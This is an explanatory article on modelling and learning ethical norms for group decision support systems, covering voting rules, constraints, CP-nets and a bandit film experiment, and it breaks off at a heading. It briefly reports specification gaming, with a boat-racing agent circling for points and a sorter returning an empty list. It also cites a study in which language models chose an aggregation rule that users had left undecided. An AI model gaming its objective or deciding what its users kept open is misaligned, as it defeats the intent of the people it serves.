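# Learning ethical guidelines from examples and building them into group decision support systems

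## What a group decision aid does, and why preferences alone are not enough

A group decision support system is software that helps several people settle on a choice. In *A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems*, DeSanctis and Gallupe (1987) defined it broadly as a mix of communication, computing and decision support technology that helps a group formulate and solve unstructured problems. They sorted such systems into three levels by how far each intervenes in the decision. Research on ethical norms mostly concerns a narrower kind of system that intervenes a good deal. It takes the preferences of several people and recommends one option, or a ranking of options, to the group. A norm here is a standard for which options are required, allowed or forbidden in a given situation. Researchers want such a system to learn its norms from evidence, such as past cases that people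 have marked acceptable or unacceptable, and then to follow them in its recommendations.

*Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) counts Doodle, the web tool for finding a meeting time, as a very basic group decision aid, and also describes systems that help software teams decide which requirements come first. MusicFX, which McCarthy and Anagnost presented in 1998, picked radio stations for a gym based on the tastes of whoever was exercising there. Two years later, the film site MovieLens added PolyLens, which pooled the preferences of groups that its users had set up. Users liked both systems, but Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* that few such systems have reached everyday use since, and that most studies with real users have tested research prototypes in controlled settings. They suspect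 that friends choosing a film would rather talk it over in a messaging app, and they propose a chat assistant, built on a language model, that supports the discussion instead of giving them a ranked list.

### A committee with four proposals

For example, a charitable foundation's five-member committee might have money for only one of four proposed projects. Clinic would run a mobile clinic, Meals would provide school breakfasts, Library would repair a branch library, and Records would use a hospital's patient files, without asking the patients, to predict which residents are likely to fall ill. Each member gives the system a preference ranking, an ordering of the options from most to least wanted.

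| Place | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Records | Records | Records | Clinic | Meals |
| 2nd | Clinic | Meals | Clinic | Meals | Clinic |
| 3rd | Meals | Clinic | Library | Library | Library |
| 4th | Library | Library | Meals | Records | Records |

The system takes these rankings and recommends a project. It uses an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines several people's preferences into one for the group. Other systems take star ratings or lists of acceptable options instead of rankings.

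Majority vote compares the options two at a time, and x beats y if more members rank x above y than y above x. Records beats every rival by three to two. With three or more options, there may be none that beats all the others. If a third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third y above z above x, and the rest z above x above y, then every option loses to another by two to one. Condorcet found this cycle in the eighteenth century (*Social Choice Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

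The Borda count, which takes its name from Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, avoids cycles by awarding points by rank. With k options, a first place earns k points, a second place k − 1, and so on down to 1 for last place. An option's score is the sum over all members:

$$B(x) = \sum_i \left(k + 1 - \mathrm{rank}_i(x)\right)$$

Clinic gets 3 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 15 points, Records 14, Meals 13 and Library 8. Clinic therefore wins under the Borda count, while Records wins under majority vote. The five rankings don't determine which rule the committee ought to use.

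The software itself may choose the rule for combining preferences. The recommender in *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) computes the results of six aggregation rules, ranks the rules, and recommends from the list produced by the top-ranked one. General-purpose language models also make this choice, but less explicitly. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three of them (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) two users' ratings of five options. In the key cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the option that left the less satisfied user best off. When the request left open who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models still committed to a single option in 93 to 98% of these cases. When the users explicitly kept that decision for themselves, the three models together committed once in 3,600 cases. In a separate test, all three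 applied either rule without error when told which to use, so an inability to follow a rule does not explain why they committed to an option when none was specified.

### When the winner is an option the group holds to be wrong

Suppose all five members agree, when asked directly, that nobody should use patients' files without the patients' consent. Three of them still ranked Records first. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) compares such cases to a driver who wants to get home fast but accepts the speed limit, or a diner who has favourite foods but follows a doctor's diet. People have both wants and limits, and the limits normally take priority, but the committee's ranking form collected only the wants.

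Majority vote therefore funds a project that every member considers wrong. The Borda count chooses Clinic instead, but only by one point. If Dan moved Records above Meals and Library to second place on his ballot, Records would win by 16 to 15, even though he would still rank it below Clinic. This is a well-known weakness of the Borda count (it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives). It gives Dan a reason to rank Clinic's strongest rival last whatever he thinks of its ethics, so a last place on a ballot is poor evidence that a member considers a project wrong.

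The problem gets worse when members agree more. If all five rank Records first, majority vote and the Borda count both select it, and every member gets their first choice. A more sophisticated voting rule would not help, because any rule that meets the weak Pareto principle also selects Records. That principle requires the group to prefer x to y whenever every member does.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when a voter changes sides. Treating both options alike is called neutrality, and it means that if all the votes switched, the result would switch too. Neutrality is attractive when the options are candidates for office, but a neutral rule cannot take into account that one option is impermissible, because that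 fact concerns the option and does not appear in the votes. Giving the system an ethical norm therefore means deliberately breaking neutrality. One precedent, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the presumption of innocence, which can justify a jury rule that requires more votes to convict than to acquit.

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen showed that unanimous preference can also conflict with individual rights. In his example, two men, Lewd and Prude, disagree about who should read a scandalous novel. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. Prude most wants nobody to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants Lewd to read it. If each man has the final say over his own reading, "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads" because Lewd prefers it, and "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads" because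 Prude prefers it. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the group's preferences form a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can respect both unanimity and even these two minimal rights for every possible set of preferences. The patients in the Records case are worse off than either man because they have no vote.

Asking the members to take their norms into account when they rank the projects would not ensure that the committee follows those norms. Some members would do so conscientiously, but if three of the five gave consent little weight that day, they would outvote the two who gave it more, and the committee would have no way to hold anyone to the standard that all five endorsed.

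### Ethics as one more voter

Systematic work on the problem began with a $275,000 grant to Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova who had worked on constraints, preferences and voting. It was one of 37 awards for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial" that the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, announced in 2015. The awards totaled about $7 million and were funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Most projects were to start by that September and run for up to three years, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The institute's summary of Rossi's project, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, set out a plan to replace plain preference aggregation with a "fusion" of constraints, values, ethics and preferences, and to develop ways of learning ethical principles.

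*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) was the first statement of the idea. Joshua Greene, a psychologist, wrote it with the philosopher John Tasioulas and the computer scientists Rossi, Kristen Brent Venable and Brian Williams. It was among the winners of a competition for long-range research ideas at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (Wright, 2016, *Great Innovative Idea*). The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. Its most useful contribution is the question of whether the ethical principles of a group decision system can be modelled "just like the preferences of another dummy agent" or need different treatment.

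The dummy agent is appealing because decades of work on representing and combining preferences might carry over to ethics with little change. *Moral Preferences*, Rossi's slides for a talk from the same period, describes an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and returns a partial ordering of the possible actions, and a preference ranking is also an ordering.

If all five committee members rank Records first and the system adds a sixth ballot for the consent norm that ranks it last, Records still wins. It gets 21 Borda points, while no other project can get more than 19, and it wins a majority vote by five to one. A norm treated as an ordinary voter loses whenever enough members want to break it, so it does little to constrain them. The system could instead give the sixth ballot more weight than the other five together. But that ballot would then also decide between Clinic and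 Library, where the consent norm is irrelevant, unless the rule lets it rank the two as tied and leaves the choice to the members.

Greene and colleagues did not settle the question. They noted that feasibility constraints could express a very simple kind of value, and that many principles come in degrees and so look more like preferences. They also asked whether individual and group principles need separate models. Rossi's diagram of moral collective decision making includes both. Each member supplies an ethical ordering alongside a preference ordering, and a social ethical ordering and a set of shared principles are further inputs.

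By 2018 the emphasis had moved from voters to limits on what a system may do. Rossi and Mattei argued for "ethically bounded AI", in which ethical principles set the boundaries within which a system is free to pursue its goal. They were concerned about programs that reach a high score by unwelcome means, such as a boat-racing agent that kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the course, or a sorting program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted. A committee's voting rule has a similar weakness on a small scale, since it considers only the members' rankings. Rossi and Mattei also asked who should decide where the boundaries lie, but offered no answer.

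The US National Science Foundation (NSF) then funded a project titled *Modeling and Learning Ethical Principles for Embedding into Group Decision Support Systems*. The grants database Grantome lists a budget period from January 2021 to December 2023 and $167,374 for Tulane University, one of the partners. The project's abstract includes "which ideas to fund" among its everyday examples of group decisions. The project aims to model ethical principles, to learn individual principles from data and aggregate them, and to embed the result in a system for groups. The publications that the NSF lists under the award address parts of these aims and include a study of when people think it acceptable to jump a queue, a method for balancing goals against ethical constraints, and theory on how to weight expert reviewers. None of their abstracts describes a group system that uses a learned norm to produce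 a recommendation.

### Stating norms, learning them, or both

In the top-down approach, the norm comes from people who state it as an explicit rule. The foundation might write into its charter that no project may use personal records without consent. Anyone can read such a rule and argue with it, but applying it is harder. Greene and colleagues observe that even "don't lie" is not specified in terms a machine can act on, since the machine must first recognise which communications would be lies. To apply the charter rule, a program would likewise have to tell from a proposal whether the project uses personal records and whether the people concerned agreed. Strict rules also give wrong results in circumstances that their makers did not foresee, a problem that Aristotle discussed under the name of equity. According to Rossi's slides, top-down rules for every situation work only in very narrow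 domains.

In the bottom-up approach, the system learns the norm from examples. The committee marks thirty past proposals as acceptable or unacceptable, and a learning method looks for what separates the two groups. Nobody has to put the norm into words, which helps when people can recognise a bad case more easily than they can define one. Rossi warns that a system that learns by watching people could miss basic ethical principles. It may also learn the wrong norm. If every unacceptable proposal happened to come from a hospital, "reject proposals from hospitals" would fit the examples as well as "reject the use of files without consent".

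Hybrid approaches combine rule-based and data-based methods. Greene and colleagues sketched one modelled on human moral judgement. The system starts with simple rules about actions and rough cost-benefit calculations, then learns either more complex rules or when to trust its calculations. The starting rules narrow the possible responses, and the learning adds some flexibility. They offered this as one example strategy, and the NSF project later made combining the two kinds of method an explicit goal.

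All three approaches have to go through the same steps. They start from evidence, which for the foundation could be the marked proposals, the record of past grants, the judgements of outside experts or the charter. The method uses this evidence to produce the learned norm, which is a rule, score or policy. The learned norm can differ from the intended norm, the one the committee wants the system to follow whether or not anyone has written it down. Next, somebody has to combine the norms of several people, because Dan may reject any use of patient files while Ana accepts it once the hospital has removed the names. The combined norm then affects the recommendation. The system might remove Records from the list before counting, in which case Clinic wins under both rules, or it might only deduct points from Records.

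The last step is to check whether the learned norm matches the intended one, and a single good recommendation is weak evidence that it does. A system that had learned "reject hospitals" would also reject Records, and the committee would not notice the error until the system rejected the hospital's request for money to repair its roof.

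## How an ethical norm can be written as a constraint or an objective

A learned consent norm can affect a recommendation only after someone writes it in a form the system can calculate with. The choice of form matters because the same norm can block the Records project under one formula and allow it under another.

To compare the formulas, suppose Dan and Eva move Records to the top of their ballots and keep their other choices in the same order. All five members now rank Records first. The Borda scores B(x) are 20 for Records, 13 for Clinic, 11 for Meals and 6 for Library. Let v(x) be 1 if project x uses personal records without consent and 0 if it doesn't, so only Records has v = 1.

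### Hard constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that every recommended option must meet:

$$\text{maximise } B(x) \quad \text{subject to } v(x) = 0$$

Clinic wins with 13 points. It would still win if 500 members voted in the same proportions, because no number of votes can make Records eligible. (Removing Records before the count instead of after it can change the other projects' scores, and sometimes the winner.)

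Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, match hard constraints with deontological ethics, which sorts actions into permissible, impermissible and obligatory. They call an action impermissible if it fails a constraint, permissible if it is one of several that meet every constraint, and obligatory if it is the only one that does. Oddly, this definition would make funding Clinic obligatory if Meals and Library withdrew their applications, even though nothing about the clinic had changed. They also concede that Kant's own criteria are far from a list of forbidden combinations, and suggest writing separate constraints for separate domains.

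Hard constraints can also leave the system with nothing to recommend. If the foundation added a rule that a project must serve every district, and only Records did, no project would meet both rules. The committee could then ask for new proposals, but that would be little help if it had to spend the money by the end of the year.

### Soft constraints and penalties

A soft constraint may be broken at a stated cost. The simplest version subtracts a penalty λ from any project that breaks the norm:

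$$\text{maximise } B(x) - \lambda\, v(x)$$

Records now scores 20 − λ, so Clinic wins only if λ is above 7. On the original ballots, Clinic was a point ahead, so any penalty would have been enough. The more the members want to break the norm, the larger the penalty has to be.

With five members and four projects, Records can lead the best of the others by at most 10 points. A penalty above 10 therefore has the same effect as a hard constraint whenever at least one project complies. But Borda totals grow with the size of the group. If fifty members voted in the same proportions as these five, Records would lead by 70, and a penalty of 10 would not change the result. To guarantee the same effect as a hard constraint for a group of any size, the foundation would need to set the penalty at more than two points per member.

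Greene and colleagues point out that a hard constraint is a soft constraint with two levels, satisfied and violated. With more levels, the system can distinguish a hospital that missed a few consent forms from one that never sent any. It then needs a rule for combining several norms, and the choice of rule can change the outcome. Suppose one proposal scores 0.1 for consent and 1.0 for equal access, while another scores 0.5 on both. Weighted constraints turn each shortfall into a penalty and add the penalties. The first proposal's total is 0.9 and the second's is 1.0, so the first wins despite its low score for consent. Fuzzy constraints use each proposal's lowest score as its overall score, so the second wins by 0.5 to 0.1.

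Loreggia and colleagues connect the weighted version with utilitarianism and the fuzzy version with the view that a violation in any part affects the whole option. The fuzzy version has a weakness too, because it ignores everything except the lowest score. A proposal that scored 0.5 for consent and 1.0 for access would tie with the rival that scored 0.5 on both.

In either version, good access can at best avoid adding to the penalty, so it can't cancel a breach of consent. But some people think that enough good can justify a bad act. Greene and colleagues mention an extension, bipolar preferences, that has levels of satisfaction as well as rejection.

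### Weighted objectives

An objective is a quantity that the system tries to make as large or as small as possible. A weighted objective puts preferences and the norm on a common scale and adds them:

$$F(x) = s\,P(x) + (1-s)\,N(x)$$

Here P(x) measures how much the group likes option x, N(x) measures how well x meets the norm, and s is the weight on preference, all between 0 and 1. If option X has a preference score of 0.9 and a norm score of 0.2, and option Y has scores of 0.5 and 0.9, then X's total is 0.2 + 0.7s and Y's is 0.9 − 0.4s. The totals are equal at s = 7/11, or about 0.64.

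| Weight s on preference | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | Y |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.66 | Y |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.62 | X |

When s is above 0.64, X, the less ethical option, wins. A lower weight may also let X win if the group's preferences change. At s = 0.6, if X's preference score rises from 0.9 to 1.0, its total becomes 0.68 and it overtakes Y, even though the weight and the norm are unchanged. A constraint requiring N(x) to be at least 0.5 would exclude X however popular it became.

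A weighted objective can also fail to select a compromise that a constraint would select. An option Z with a preference score of 0.65 and a norm score of 0.6 would win under the constraint, because it is the better liked of the two acceptable options. Under the weighted objective, no value of s makes Z the winner. Even where X and Y tie, at about 0.65 each, Z scores only 0.63.

The constraint has the opposite fault, because it depends only on whether an option's norm score passes the threshold. An option that scores 0.49 is excluded while one that scores 0.51 is allowed, and Y's much better score gives it no advantage over other options above the threshold.

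Researchers' label for a norm doesn't always match its form. Rossi and Mattei describe a recommender that learns one policy from rewards and another from a teacher's examples of correct behaviour. They call the learned norms "behavioral constraints", but the designer can set a parameter anywhere between following only the norms and following only the rewards, so in practice the norms act more like a term in a weighted objective.

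### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the system compares options on the norm first and uses preferences only to break ties:

$$x \text{ beats } y \ \text{ if } N(x) > N(y), \ \text{ or if } N(x) = N(y) \text{ and } B(x) > B(y)$$

Under strict priority with a yes-or-no consent norm, Clinic, Meals and Library tie on the norm, and Clinic wins with 13 points. The hard constraint gives the same result, but when every project breaks the norm to some degree, strict priority still produces a recommendation, which is the project that breaks it least.

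*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) endorses this ordering in words, stating that principles should override preferences when the two conflict. How well this works depends on how finely reviewers grade the options against the norm. If they score to two decimal places, Meals at 0.91 beats Clinic at 0.90 no matter how much the members prefer Clinic, and the ballots rarely affect the result. Coarser grades, such as acceptable, doubtful and unacceptable, leave more ties for the members to settle by vote.

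A weighted objective can reproduce strict priority for the norm only if norm scores change in discrete steps. With steps of 0.1, any weight on preference below about 0.09 works. If norm scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no positive weight on preference is low enough.

To handle several principles at once, Greene and colleagues propose prioritised constraints and an engine for resolving conflicts between them. The foundation might rank consent above equal access. Under strict priority, a trivial breach of consent would then outweigh a complete failure to serve the poorer districts.

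### Chance constraints

The formulas so far assume that the system knows whether a project breaks the norm. Often nobody can know in advance. Suppose the hospital promises to ask every patient, but the foundation's reviewers see an 8% chance that staff will use some files without consent. They put the risk at 1% for Clinic's booking system. A chance constraint sets a limit ε on that probability:

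$$\Pr(x \text{ violates the norm}) \le \varepsilon$$

With a limit of 5%, Clinic passes and Records fails. Greene and colleagues suggested such limits to prevent reckless behaviour under uncertainty, with solvers that rely on a model of what might happen, so the quality of the recommendation depends on the quality of that model. If the reviewers had estimated 4% instead of 8%, Records would have passed.

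The limit also doesn't account for severity. A 4% chance of misusing one patient's file and a 4% chance of exposing the whole hospital's records both pass. The overall risk also grows with the number of projects. If the foundation funds ten, each with an independent 4% risk, the chance of at least one violation is about 34%. For a series of decisions, designers can use a constrained decision process to limit the expected total of violations. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) mentions this format as a way to write fairness limits into planning.

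### CP-nets

All of these formats need numbers or a yes-or-no test, but people often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer in a given situation. A CP-net (conditional preference network) is a compact set of such statements, each of the form "in this context, prefer this value of a feature to that one, all else equal". *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) explains how to reason with them.

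Suppose the hospital offers to run Records in several ways and the system must recommend one. There are two features. The hospital can ask patients for consent or skip that step, and it can use named or anonymous files. An ethics panel writes this net:

- Asking is better than skipping.
- If the hospital asks, named files are better than anonymous ones, because doctors can then warn the patients at risk.
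- If the hospital skips consent, anonymous files are better than named ones.

The preference about names depends on consent, so consent is the "parent" of names. A net is acyclic if no chain of dependencies leads back to where it started. To find the best option in an acyclic net, the system starts with the features that have no parents, then moves to the features that depend on them, picking the better value for each. In this example, it picks asking for consent and then named files.

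To compare two options, the system looks for worsening flips, each of which changes one feature to a less preferred value. One option beats another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. In the panel's net, a single chain runs through all four options, from best to worst:

1. ask, named
2. ask, anonymous
3. skip, anonymous
4. skip, named

The committee's own preferences are simpler. It prefers to skip consent, because asking takes months, and it prefers named files, because they are more useful. "Skip, named" therefore comes first and "ask, anonymous" last. No chain connects "skip, anonymous" and "ask, named", so the net leaves them unranked. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) describes an extension, the TCP-net, that adds statements about which feature matters more. A TCP-net could rank this pair if the committee cared more about names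 than about the delay, although TCP-nets can leave other pairs unranked.

### Measuring how far preferences depart from ethics

Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable built a decision procedure on pairs of nets like these. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, explain why it keeps the two apart: designers can then choose how to combine them, and different people can supply each one. The procedure takes a single preference net, so a committee would first have to merge its members' nets. Rossi and Mattei describe the steps:

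1. Write one CP-net for the preferences and another for the ethical priorities.
2. Compute the distance between the two nets.
3. If the distance is within a first threshold, the preferences are "close enough", and the system follows them.
4. If not, go down the preference ordering until an option is a "satisfactory compromise". A second threshold, on the distance between decisions, defines what counts as one.

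Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, define the distance between two CP-nets by adapting Kendall's tau, a standard way of comparing rankings. Each pair of options adds 1 to a total if the two nets rank it in opposite ways, 0 if they agree or both leave it unranked, and a penalty p if only one net ranks it, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1. The distance is the total divided by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks.

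The panel's net and the committee's net agree on one of the six pairs of options and disagree on four, and only the panel's net ranks the sixth. With each disagreement counted as 1 and the sixth pair as p = 0.5, the distance is 4.5/6, or 0.75. If the first threshold is 0.3, this distance is too large for the committee to simply have its favourite. Suppose the second threshold allows an option at most one place below the panel's best. "Skip, named" fails because it is three places below. Of the next two options, "skip, anonymous" also fails because it is two places below, but "ask, named" is the panel's first choice, so the system recommends it. The committee keeps the named files but has to accept the delay.

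In the experiments for *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, conforming to the ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the decision maker's own preferences. That is encouraging, but the experiments didn't measure whether people would find the chosen options ethical. The procedure is also more lenient than the paper's statement that principles should override preferences, because any first threshold above zero allows some conflicts between the two.

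### Why the distance is approximated

The exact distance is slow to compute because the number of options doubles with every yes-or-no feature. Nine features give 512 options and 130,816 pairs. Loreggia and colleagues showed that even checking whether the distance is zero can't be done in polynomial time unless P = NP, so they designed two approximations that work directly from the nets' tables of statements.

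One of them, O-CPD, requires an order of the features that suits both nets, with parents first. It turns each net into a complete ranking by going through the features in that order, and a formula counts the disagreements without writing the rankings out:

$$\text{O-CPD} = \frac{\sum_{j} 2^{\,f_j + (m-1) - q_j}}{2^{\,m-1} \sum_{X} 2^{\,f_X}}$$

The sum in the numerator runs over the table rows j where the nets differ, and the sum in the denominator runs over all features X. Here m is the number of features, f is the number of features that come later in the order, and q is the number of parents. In the hospital example, the nets differ on consent, which contributes 4, and on names when the hospital skips consent, which contributes 1. The denominator is 6, so O-CPD is 5/6, or 0.83, while the true distance is 0.75. The error comes from the pair that the committee's net left unranked. A complete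 ranking has to put one of the two first, and here the pair counts as a full disagreement instead of half of one.

The other approximation, I-CPD, doesn't need a shared order. The researchers lacked real data, so they tested both approximations on randomly generated nets, 1,000 for each size from two to nine features. At nine features, the exact distance took about 33 seconds per pair to compute, and the approximations took about 27 milliseconds. On nets that shared an order, O-CPD misidentified which of two nets was closer to a third about 9% of the time, and I-CPD did so about 13% of the time.

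*CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) later trained a neural network to predict the distance between two nets, and the network was more accurate and faster than I-CPD. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues) then used this method to judge whether a course of action is closer to a user's preferences or to a set of ethical priorities. Random pairs of nets are mostly a moderate distance apart, so few of the training examples had distances near zero. This is a drawback here because a strict "close enough" test depends on telling small distances apart.

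### When one violation is grave

A more basic problem would remain even with a perfect calculation. The distance counts disagreements without asking how serious they are.

A project might have four yes-or-no features: whether the hospital asks for consent, whether work starts in March or April, which of two buildings it uses, and whether the leaflets are in colour. Both nets have one unconditional statement for each feature, and they differ on exactly one. With p = 0.5, the exact distance is 27/84, or about 0.32, whichever feature they differ on. No threshold can therefore separate a committee that wants to skip consent from one that only wants to start in March. A threshold of 0.4 allows both, while a threshold of 0.3 flags both.

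O-CPD weights the features by their position in the order. A disagreement about the first of the four gives a distance of 8/15, or 0.53, and a disagreement about the last gives 1/15, or 0.07. Putting consent first would help, but this isn't always possible because a feature has to come after its parents. The weights also halve at each step, whether or not the features become half as serious.

The second threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose it counted the features on which an option differs from the panel's best option and allowed one difference. "Skip, named" differs from "ask, named" only on consent, so it would pass, although the panel ranks it last of the four.

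Distance is better suited to finding broad disagreement. Loreggia and colleagues give the example of checking a hiring committee's preferences over candidates against diversity guidelines. The aim there is to catch a general drift away from the guidelines. A norm like consent needs its own hard constraint or strict priority, which designers can add while keeping the CP-net. *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (2017) shows that an ordering consistent with a CP-net stays consistent when impossible options are removed, and the same would hold for forbidden options. Alkhiri and Mouhoub (2022), in *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, address how to compare CP-nets that have constraints.

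### What each format can express, and at what cost

| Format | What people must supply | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | A yes-or-no test | Degrees of violation |
| Soft constraint | A cost for each violation | An absolute limit, unless the penalty exceeds any possible lead |
| Weighted objective | Scores on a common scale, and a weight | An absolute limit, and some compromises |
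| Strict priority | A ranking of options by the norm | A small breach that a large benefit would justify |
| Chance constraint | Probabilities and a limit | How serious a violation would be |
| CP-net | Comparisons in context | How much better one option is, and some orderings |

A CP-net can't represent some ordinary opinions. A member might consider asking for consent essential for named files and a waste of time for anonymous ones, and might also want named files only if the patients have agreed. Each choice then depends on the other, so the net has a cycle. No single change improves either "ask, named" or "skip, anonymous", and the net can't rank one above the other even if the member can. Soft constraints can represent any partial ordering, including this one, but someone has to supply the values.

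Adding up a separate score for each feature has the same problem, since it assumes that the value of consent doesn't depend on the names. Greene and colleagues mention a remedy, generalised additive independence, which adds up scores for small groups of features, so consent and names would share one score.

For four projects, most of these formats require negligible computation, because a program can score each project. Computation becomes a problem when the system has to assemble an option from its features, since twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations. Finding the best option under hard or soft constraints is computationally hard in general, although fuzzy constraints are manageable when the links between features form a tree. Chance constraints also require modelling the uncertainty.

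Finding the best option in an acyclic CP-net takes linear time, but deciding whether one option beats another can be very slow. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* warns that this may be unacceptable for a machine that must choose quickly between two catastrophic options. A grants committee has more time, and it may not need the full comparison. Boutilier and colleagues showed that any set of options can be put in an order consistent with an acyclic net by using a faster test, which establishes only that one option can go ahead of another without contradicting the net. Where the net leaves two projects unranked, the algorithm determines their order in the list, so the committee should not read that order as a preference.

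## Learning norms from cases marked acceptable or unacceptable

All of these formats require an existing way to tell whether a project breaks the norm, or by how much. If the foundation has only a file of past proposals that the committee marked acceptable or unacceptable, a learning method has to infer from those marks how to tell the two apart. Some methods produce a numerical policy, a set of weights that scores any new option, while others produce rules that people can read.

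### Learning a norm with a contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is a model of repeated choice. The system receives a description of the situation, picks one of several actions, and then receives the reward for that action only. For example, a film service that recommends a thriller gets the viewer's rating of the thriller, but not the rating they would have given a comedy. The system therefore has to balance trying unfamiliar actions against repeating the ones that have worked.

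Thompson sampling is a common way to strike this balance. It describes the situation at time t as a list of numbers c(t) and assumes that the expected reward of action k is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are unknown, so the system keeps a probability distribution over each action's weights. At each step it draws a set of weights for every action from these distributions, picks the action with the highest resulting score, and uses the reward to update that action's distribution. Actions with little data have wide distributions, so their scores are sometimes high enough for the system to try them.

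Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, extended this method to learn a norm as well as a reward. (This is the recommender that Rossi and Mattei described.) Their algorithm, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, has two phases. In the teaching phase the system makes N choices, and after each one a teacher reveals whether the norm allows it. The system stores the result as a set of norm weights, μᵉ. In the recommendation phase the teacher is gone. The system sees only rewards, such as film ratings, and learns a separate set of reward weights, μ, from them. To choose an action, it draws from both distributions and combines the draws:

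$$k(t) = \arg\max_k \left[\sigma\, \tilde{\mu}_k(t)^\top c(t) + (1-\sigma)\, \tilde{\mu}^e_k(t)^\top c(t)\right]$$

The designer sets σ, the weight on reward, between 0 and 1. This is the same weighted objective as before, except that the system has learned both terms.

### What the regret bound allows

Regret is the reward a system loses compared with one that always makes the best choice. Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the total regret after T recommendations is at most

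$$\sigma\, A(T) + (1-\sigma)\, C\, T$$

A(T) is the usual limit for Thompson sampling. It grows in proportion to T^((1+z)/2) ln T, where z is a constant between 0 and 1, so the loss per recommendation from this term shrinks towards zero as the system learns. C is a constant that depends on the two sets of weights. The term that contains it grows linearly with T, so the system may lose the same amount on every recommendation for as long as it runs. This is to be expected when a system obeys a norm, because if the norm forbids the best-rated film, the system can't recover the lost reward by learning more.

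The paper draws the conclusion that the ordinary limit returns when the norm and the reward favour the same actions. (The formula as printed adds the two sets of weights, but this conclusion seems to need their difference.)

A second theorem compares the system with an ideal one that also mixes reward and norm, using some ideal weight σ*, and the limit on regret no longer has a linear term. It's hard to see how this could hold for every σ the designer might pick. If the system follows only the norm and the ideal follows only the reward, the system can lose a fixed amount each time, as in the first theorem. The guarantee is therefore most useful to a designer who has already found roughly the right weight, and the algorithm doesn't help to find it.

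### The film experiment

The researchers took ratings from MovieLens, keeping the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings, and filled in missing ratings with predicted ones. MovieLens doesn't record which films are unsuitable for which users, so they made up a norm. They assigned each user an age band at random, in line with US census figures, and built a table of seven age bands by ten genres that marked each combination as allowed or forbidden. A film was ruled out for a user if any of its genres was forbidden for that user's age band. The system is given a film and picks which of the 100 users to recommend it to, which is a slightly unusual set-up.

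For comparison, they ran a system that had the table itself and could never break the norm. The results below are for 50,000 recommendations after 100,000 teaching examples. During teaching, one version of the learning system chose at random and the other used Thompson sampling.

| Weight σ on reward | Average regret, random teaching | Violations, random teaching | Violations, learner's own choices |
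|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 0 | 489 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 | 542 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 | 734 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 | 2,413 |
| 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 | 22,900 |
| System with the table | 0.229 | 0 | 0 |

With random teaching, a system that used only ratings broke the norm in 55% of its recommendations. Giving the norm a quarter of the weight (σ = 0.75) cut that to 5%, and giving it half the weight cut it to 0.4%. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 multiplied the violations by eleven and reduced regret by only 0.012, so the higher setting was a poor tradeoff. The researchers could see this only because they had the table and could count violations. A designer without it would get no such feedback during the recommendation phase.

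At σ = 0.25, the system had slightly lower regret than the one with the table (0.222 against 0.229) and no violations.

That gap probably means little, because the regret of the system with the table differed by 0.022 between two sets of runs, about three times the gap, even though that system doesn't use the teaching examples. Its regret was 0.229 in the random-teaching runs with 100,000 examples and 0.207 in the matching runs where the other systems chose their own cases.

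### Why random teaching worked better

The system learned the norm better from random teaching than from cases it chose itself. At σ = 0, violations after random teaching fell from 177 with 5,000 examples to 1 with 50,000 and none with 100,000. When the system chose its own cases, violations fell from 787 with 5,000 examples to 224 with 75,000, then rose to 489 with 100,000. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the result surprising but don't explain it.

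A likely reason is that Thompson sampling treats the teacher's approval as a reward. Once it finds users who are allowed to see a kind of film, it keeps picking them and rarely tests the others. This earns frequent approval during teaching but leaves the norm weights for the other users uncertain. The recommendation phase draws from these distributions, and an occasional high draw makes a forbidden choice look acceptable. Random teaching, by contrast, gives each user about 1,000 of the 100,000 examples, including many forbidden ones.

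The foundation could make the same mistake by asking the committee to mark only proposals that the system predicts the committee will approve. The system would then get few examples of unacceptable proposals and learn little about what makes them unacceptable.

### When obeying the norm always costs reward

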